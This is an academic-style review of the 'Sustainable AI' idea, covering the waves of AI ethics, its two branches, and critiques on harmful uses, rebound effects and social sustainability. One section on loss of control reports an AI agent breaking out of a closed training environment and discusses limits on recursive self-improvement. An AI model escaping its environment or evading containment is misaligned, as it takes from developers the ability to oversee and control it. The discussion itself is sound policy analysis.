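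"Fanciful scenarios of robot uprisings" is a poor description of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter. They end with superintelligence and raise the possibility that such a system might wipe out humanity, but they also warn readers against judging the future by what would make a good film. They think asking whether AIs will be "good or evil" may be an example of that mistake.

A better argument for her impatience is that people have limited attention, and speculation about the future can divert it from present harms. In *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, Birhane and van Dijk argue this about robot rights, a debate they think distracts moral philosophy from the oppressive use of AI against vulnerable groups. The same objection could also apply to speculation about losing control of AI.

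There is little sign, however, that a focus on superintelligence led ethics guidelines to overlook the environment. The guidelines that overlooked it were largely about the concerns of van Wynsberghe's second wave. Another review that Bolte and colleagues cite grouped the principles in such documents under eight themes, which included privacy, accountability, transparency and fairness as well as safety and human control of technology.

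Loss of control has also become much harder to dismiss as fanciful. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment.

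On the same day, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems would design ever more capable successors. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed this process in 2014 and traced the idea to a 1965 paper. As StanislavKrym (2026) noted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei also delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

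Governments have also begun to act. Amodei mentions White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that favours placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

None of this shows how large the danger is, and companies have commercial reasons to want their rivals under the same rules. But both companies accepted delays in a very competitive industry, which is some evidence that their concern is sincere. Van Wynsberghe's phrase was easier to defend in early 2021, when AI systems were far less capable. The worry about attention is still partly justified, since none of the five principles Amodei lists concerns energy or emissions.

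Van Wynsberghe's own concept of sustainability gives her a reason to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Owe and Baum (2021), in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that because sustainability is about the future, it can imply paying more attention to long-term AI. If development is sustainable only when future generations can meet their needs, a technology that might prevent those generations from existing is a sustainability problem. Van Wynsberghe could reply that the risk is too small or too uncertain to guide policy, but her paper does not argue this.

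### Are they waves?

The word "wave" suggests that each set of concerns gives way to the next. Bolte and van Wynsberghe accept that the first two waves coexist, and describe the shift between them as a general tendency. They thought the 2024 closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom had worked, might be a sign that interest in superintelligence was fading, though they warned against firm conclusions. Two years later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing essays about superintelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* avoids the difficulty by arranging current debates by theme, with privacy, employment and superintelligence side by side.

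Dividing AI ethics into waves also mixes what ethicists worry about with whether they examine a single AI system or the structures around it. These are separate matters, because ethicists can study any of the worries in either way.

| Worry | Examining a single system | Examining the structures around it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Predict and limit the carbon from one training run | Ask whether cheaper computing increases total energy use |
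| Bias | Build fairness rules into a model | Ask which social hierarchies produce the unequal outcomes |
| Loss of control | Look inside a model to see what it is doing | Change the competition that pushes companies to hurry |

OpenAI's proposal belongs mainly in the bottom right-hand cell. OpenAI argues that careful companies would fall behind without shared rules, so its proposal relies on changing the industry's structure to make AI safer. By Bolte and van Wynsberghe's definition this is a third-wave approach, but it addresses a worry that van Wynsberghe placed in the first wave. Bolte and van Wynsberghe's political question about who gains also applies, because a leading company is proposing rules for its own industry. According to Constantin, OpenAI does not specify who would check that companies obeyed the limits or what would happen to one that broke them.

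## Has the division into two branches held up?

Many researchers have adopted van Wynsberghe's two branches, and the division still separates two easily confused questions, what AI can do for the environment and what building and running AI does to it. It works less well as a way to classify the whole subject. It has no clear place for AI that is used for environmentally damaging purposes, such as software that helps an oil company extract more oil. Van Wynsberghe and a colleague tried to sort the research literature into the two branches but gave up.

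### Who uses it

Paperguide, a search tool for academic papers, listed 823 citations of van Wynsberghe's paper in May 2026. That is a large number for a six-page opinion paper, but it is only a rough guide because Paperguide doesn't name the database behind the count. Nor does a citation show that the writer used the division. Some writers mention the paper only as an early call for ethicists to think about the environment.

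Other researchers have used the two branches, and the branch names have proved more useful than the umbrella term "Sustainable AI". *Bridging the Gap* credits van Wynsberghe with the umbrella term and explains it through both branches. One literature review sorted its sources under the two headings and found them fairly evenly balanced. Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026), in *The ethics in sustainable AI*, found instead that most of the literature is about using AI for sustainability. The phrase "Sustainable AI" made it harder for them to find work on AI's own footprint. Schütze's *The Problem of Sustainable AI* introduces the phrase as an umbrella term for using AI against climate change and other sustainability problems, which is only van Wynsberghe's first branch.

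Van Wynsberghe also built institutions around the idea. Her group at Bonn is called the Sustainable AI Lab, and the university held a conference on "Sustainable AI" in 2021. The journal *Sustainability* ran a special issue on the "hidden costs of AI", which closed to submissions in February 2022. That year the journal published two papers she co-wrote, the paper on an "ethics of desirability" and one in which she and Scott Robbins warned that societies could become locked into an AI infrastructure they cannot sustain.

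### Was the division new?

Lorenz Hilty and colleagues made a similar distinction for information technology in general well before 2021. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, use this older scheme, which has three levels. First-order effects come from making, running and discarding the equipment. Second-order effects come from what people do with it. Third-order effects are slower changes in behaviour and the economy, such as people buying more of something because computers have made it cheaper.

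The sustainability of AI corresponds roughly to the first of Hilty's three levels, and AI for sustainability to the beneficial half of the second. Van Wynsberghe does not cite Hilty. Starting from the three levels would have given her categories for harmful uses and slow economic effects, both of which her critics say she left out.

A 2019 report by Larsson and colleagues for the AI Sustainability Center, a Swedish organisation, defined "Sustainable AI" before van Wynsberghe did. Its definition, which Owe and Baum quote, describes an approach in which AI's effects on people and society matter as much as commercial benefits or efficiency. The report was about accountability, bias, misuse and transparency, which are mostly concerns that van Wynsberghe assigned to the second wave of AI ethics. Her definition was new in including the environment. She claimed only to be the first to define the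 term in an academic article, and that claim holds because the report was not an academic article.

### When does a system deserve the label?

In 2023, van Wynsberghe and Sophia Falk tried to find out what kind of research people were publishing in the two branches. Their database search returned 8,756 publications, or about 6,700 after they removed duplicates and some formats. The number published each year began to climb steeply in 2018, three years before van Wynsberghe's paper, and reached almost 2,000 in 2022. They gave up sorting the publications because they found no shared understanding of what counted as AI for sustainability. Some papers used the word "sustainability" for little more than ordinary gains in efficiency.

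An influential example of generous counting is a 2020 study by Vinuesa and colleagues, which found that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, including 93 per cent of those under the environmental goals. The political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra replied that such attractive percentages needed much more explanation and analysis than a short article could give. Falk and van Wynsberghe add that the study defined AI so broadly that almost any software able to make predictions would qualify. Finding that AI could help with a target also doesn't show that it is doing so.

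Falk and van Wynsberghe therefore proposed three labels. The lowest, "AI in an application domain", says only where people use a system, for example in farming. "AI towards sustainability" is for systems that provide useful information. To earn the top label, "AI for sustainability", a system must meet three conditions:

- it monitors something or provides information;
- it is connected to an action that contributes to an environmental goal, such as lower freshwater use or less chemical pollution;
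- someone has analysed the sustainability of the system itself.

A model that forecasts household electricity use meets only the first condition. Policy makers might use the forecast to plan for more renewable power or to order enough imported gas. A crop-spraying system called xarvio meets the first two conditions. It recognises weeds and sets the amount of spray within milliseconds. In Brazil it cut weed spraying by an average of 61 per cent, and in European trials on cereals it cut fungicide use by 30 per cent.

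Van Wynsberghe claimed in 2021 that AI for sustainability "cannot" succeed without attention to AI's own footprint. The third condition turns that claim into a rule about who may use a label. Since hardly anyone carries out such analyses, Falk and van Wynsberghe decline to give any system the top label for now. They want developers to reduce the damage, and as a first step to calculate and publish the emissions from training, but they don't say what result would disqualify a system.

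Their case for requiring action rests on the floods that killed 184 people in western Germany in July 2021. Officials knew that flooding was likely, but about a third of the people surveyed afterwards had received no warning. Among those who had been warned, 85 per cent did not expect the flood to be severe. This is good evidence that information alone may change nothing. But it doesn't show that a system that acts is better than one that informs, because a clear warning that people followed would have saved lives.

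Falk and van Wynsberghe accept in a footnote that a person can carry out the action. The household forecast would then qualify only where a grid operator used it to run a gas plant less, so the label would describe a particular use of the model rather than the model itself. That seems right, and it would be simpler to ask whether anything in the environment improved compared with what would have happened otherwise. The action requirement is a reasonable substitute when nobody has measured this, but it favours automatic systems over equally useful forecasts.

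### Thin and thick sustainability

Jan-Christoph Heilinger, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed an even stricter test in 2023. They kept van Wynsberghe's two branches, which they describe as the ends AI serves and the means of producing it, and divided each into an environmental and a social part. A system that does well on some of these four parts has "thin" sustainability. Only a system that does well on every part that applies to it has "thick" sustainability and deserves to be called sustainable without qualification.

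They use the test to criticise carbon labels, which would show how much carbon dioxide and computing went into an algorithm. Such a label describes the company's means but doesn't show whether its goals deserve to be called sustainable. A firm could train a model on clean power, advertise that, and use the model for something harmful.

A carbon label can still be useful. Someone choosing between two translation models of equal quality already knows the purpose and needs only the footprint. A company could mislead people by presenting a low footprint as proof that the whole system is sustainable, but a label that gave emissions in tonnes and avoided the word "sustainable" would largely prevent that.

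Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel consider the objection that thin sustainability is better than none. They answer that the word should stand for an ambitious goal, because companies and governments gain public acceptance by using it. They accept that no existing AI might qualify. A standard that every system fails works well against false advertising, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between two imperfect designs. The four separate answers are more useful to that engineer than the overall verdict.

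### The oil company's model

Kunkel and colleagues have the most serious objection to the two branches. They use "AI against sustainability" for any use of AI that harms the environment, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Their examples include fossil fuel extraction, deep-sea mining and targeted advertising. Their scheme can be set out as follows:

| | The AI system itself | What people use it for |
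|---|---|---|
| More environmental harm | Sustainability of AI (the harm it tries to reduce) | AI against sustainability |
| Less environmental harm | Unlikely, because every AI system uses energy and materials | AI for sustainability |

Suppose an oil company trains a model to locate oil that its engineers would have missed. Training emits 552 tonnes of CO2e, the estimate for GPT-3, and the company recovers an extra million barrels. Burning a barrel of oil emits roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra oil would emit about 430,000 tonnes, nearly 780 times as much as the training. Some of this oil would replace oil from other producers, but even if only a tenth of it added to world consumption, the added emissions would be 78 times those from training. Halving the emissions from training would save only 276 tonnes, a tiny share of the total.

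This engineer's work would count as progress in the sustainability of AI, but the model would fall outside AI for sustainability because nobody is using it for an environmental goal. The case is plausible. Kunkel and colleagues cite an industry estimate that AI and other digital technology can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20 per cent.

Van Wynsberghe's wider definition does cover the case. She wrote that AI must not make society unsustainable "through its development and use", and a model that increases oil consumption violates that requirement and conflicts with her aim of "greater ecological integrity". Her policy proposals would still allow it, because they count only emissions from training and tuning. The training would probably pass a proportionality test easily if its 552 tonnes of emissions were weighed against a million barrels of oil.

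A defender of the two branches could reply that no third one is needed. Anyone who studies AI's effects on the environment should count the harmful ones too, so AI for sustainability would already include "AI against sustainability". That would be a sensible way to do the research. But the name "AI for sustainability" invites people to look for helpful projects, and someone who collects only those will miss the oil company.

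The right response is harder to identify. Better drills also increase oil production, and nobody has proposed a separate field to study their sustainability. If the problem is oil, a carbon price or a limit on extraction would deal with it whatever tools the company used. Kunkel and colleagues support carbon pricing but think the price has been too low to change behaviour. They also want AI companies to report the emissions that their customers' uses cause. That would be practical for a contract to model an oil field, where the supplier knows the purpose, but much less practical for a general chatbot used by an oil engineer.

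### Rebound effects

The two branches also leave out the rebound effects of AI. When greater efficiency makes something cheaper, people may consume more of it, which cancels part or all of the saving. If software cuts the fuel a car uses per kilometre by 20 per cent and its owner responds by driving 10 per cent further, total fuel use falls by only 12 per cent (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). If the owner drives 25 per cent further, the saving disappears. Beyond that, fuel use rises above its original level, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

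Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel use a similar example, an AI system that tunes car engines, and conclude that in an economy built on growth, the spread of AI and rising output will cancel any efficiency gains. Kunkel and colleagues say more cautiously that growth "may" do so. The size of the rebound depends on how much demand grows. A farmer whose sprayer uses 61 per cent less herbicide would have to spray more than two and a half times as much land to cancel the saving, and few farmers have that much extra land. Demand for computing has no such obvious limit. Policy matters too, since an enforced cap on total emissions prevents people from responding to cheaper energy by emitting more.

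### Is sustainable AI impossible?

Rehak (2024), in *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, expects rebound effects to consume most efficiency gains. Rehak also goes further than the other critics, arguing that sustainable AI cannot "in principle" bring about the social change that sustainability requires. Rehak gives the example of city traffic. Before a computer can optimise traffic, people have to decide whether they want shorter journeys, cleaner air, safer cycling or some mixture. In Rehak's argument, this political choice is the hardest part of the problem, and AI cannot make it for them.

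This shows that AI cannot replace politics, but AI could still be useful once a city has decided what it wants. If residents vote for cleaner air, software that times the traffic lights to reduce idling could help them get it. Rehak accepts that AI is useful for sorting waste and predicting when machines need maintenance, and recommends small, specialised models, or ordinary statistics where these work as well. Rehak considers only an AI-led transformation of society impossible, which is a much narrower claim than the title suggests.

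Rehak also coins the word "unformation" for findings that people gather instead of acting on what they already know. A government that commissions another AI survey of a dying forest may be postponing a decision to stop the logging. This is close to Falk and van Wynsberghe's reason for requiring action, but it blames the people who delay rather than the software. Other parts of the case are weaker, such as the claim that large language models are "largely used for misinformation, surveillance, and desire creation", for which Rehak cites only a blog post.

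### What should be sustained, and for whom?

Owe and Baum had asked a more basic question in 2021, a few months after van Wynsberghe's paper. They argue that anyone who calls for sustainability should say what is to be sustained and why, for how long, and how much effort it deserves. Of the 82 publications on AI and sustainability they examined, 56 treated only humans as valuable in themselves, 74 gave no time scale, and none specified how much effort to make. They also checked the review of 84 AI ethics documents that Bolte and colleagues cite, and could find only 11 documents that dealt with sustainability, not 14.

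They classify van Wynsberghe's idea of sustainability as human-centred, because she takes her definition from the Brundtland report, which is about human needs. She also writes of sustaining "environmental resources for current and future generations", and a resource is something valuable for its use, though her phrase "ecological integrity" might suggest otherwise. If a data centre threatens a rare plant that nobody uses, a human-centred view gives little reason to protect it, unlike the view that species are valuable for their own sake.

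Owe and Baum want to protect some non-human life for its own sake and to count every future period equally. Because the sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, they conclude from the second principle that lasting sustainability requires settling in space, and that the present generation's main task is to keep civilisation intact until then. A reader can accept their three questions without accepting these answers. For example, a regulator deciding on a data centre that will operate for 30 years needs to choose a time scale, but does not need to consider the next billion years.

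They also reject the three pillars that van Wynsberghe adopted. They argue that social justice among people alive today often has little effect on whether future generations can sustain themselves, even if it matters for other reasons. By contrast, Waelen and van Wynsberghe (2025), in *Considering the Social and Economic Sustainability of AI*, criticise van Wynsberghe's earlier work for discussing only the environment, and now want all three pillars to apply to both branches.

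Under AI for sustainability, this means counting projects on poverty or education as well as climate, and under the sustainability of AI, it means considering how each stage affects the people involved. Miners who dig up the metals for chips face accidents and toxic dust. Chip factories can use up water that nearby farmers depend on. Workers who label data or rate chatbots' answers are often on short contracts or paid by the task, with little legal protection. Waelen and van Wynsberghe acknowledge that these jobs help people who are shut out of other work, such as migrants who don't yet speak the local language, but say this doesn't excuse exploitation.

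The chip factory example supports their claim that the pillars are connected, because the same loss of water harms the environment, people's health and the farm economy. Their economic pillar is less developed. Most of their economic examples are about low pay and insecure work, which are also social problems. They don't explain what an economically sustainable AI industry would look like, and they leave solutions to others.

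The broader definition could also make the term "Sustainable AI" less meaningful. In 2023, Falk and van Wynsberghe quoted a warning about the word "good" in computer science: "when the movement encompasses everything, it stands for nothing". Two years later, van Wynsberghe added wages, colonial history and ideology to Sustainable AI. These are serious matters, but a company could now improve its record on only one of them and call that progress in Sustainable AI. Separate reports on carbon, water and working conditions would reduce that risk.

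### How much ethics is in the literature?

Kudina and colleagues tested how far research on AI's own environmental impact engages with ethics. They searched the database Scopus in March 2024 and found 742 publications in English. Two of them independently screened the titles and abstracts with the help of a machine-learning tool, and after further reading they kept 92 papers for close analysis. They used only one database and excluded preprints. Their search terms included "carbon footprint" and "water" but not "energy", so the search could easily miss technical studies of electricity use. The field has also grown quickly. The same search returned 2,144 titles by September 2025, compared with 761 in the original search before the language filter.

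Only 17 of the 92 papers referred to explicit ethical principles, and 11 of those relied on some form of justice or fairness. Another 57 raised no ethical issue beyond environmental impact. Four discussed the trade-off between van Wynsberghe's two branches, namely that AI built to help the environment also harms it, and three mentioned rebound effects. Most of the papers came from technical fields, which helps explain why the most common remedy was more efficient software and why 73 papers assigned responsibility to developers but only 17 to policy makers.

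The papers also shared van Wynsberghe's early focus on training. Kudina and colleagues found that 38 dealt only with training, two only with use, and 49 with both, and that just five mentioned water.

Only three of the 92 papers mentioned the possible solution of not building a system, which van Wynsberghe had stressed in 2021. One, by the bioethicist Cristina Richie, was about health care. Van Wynsberghe co-wrote the other two.
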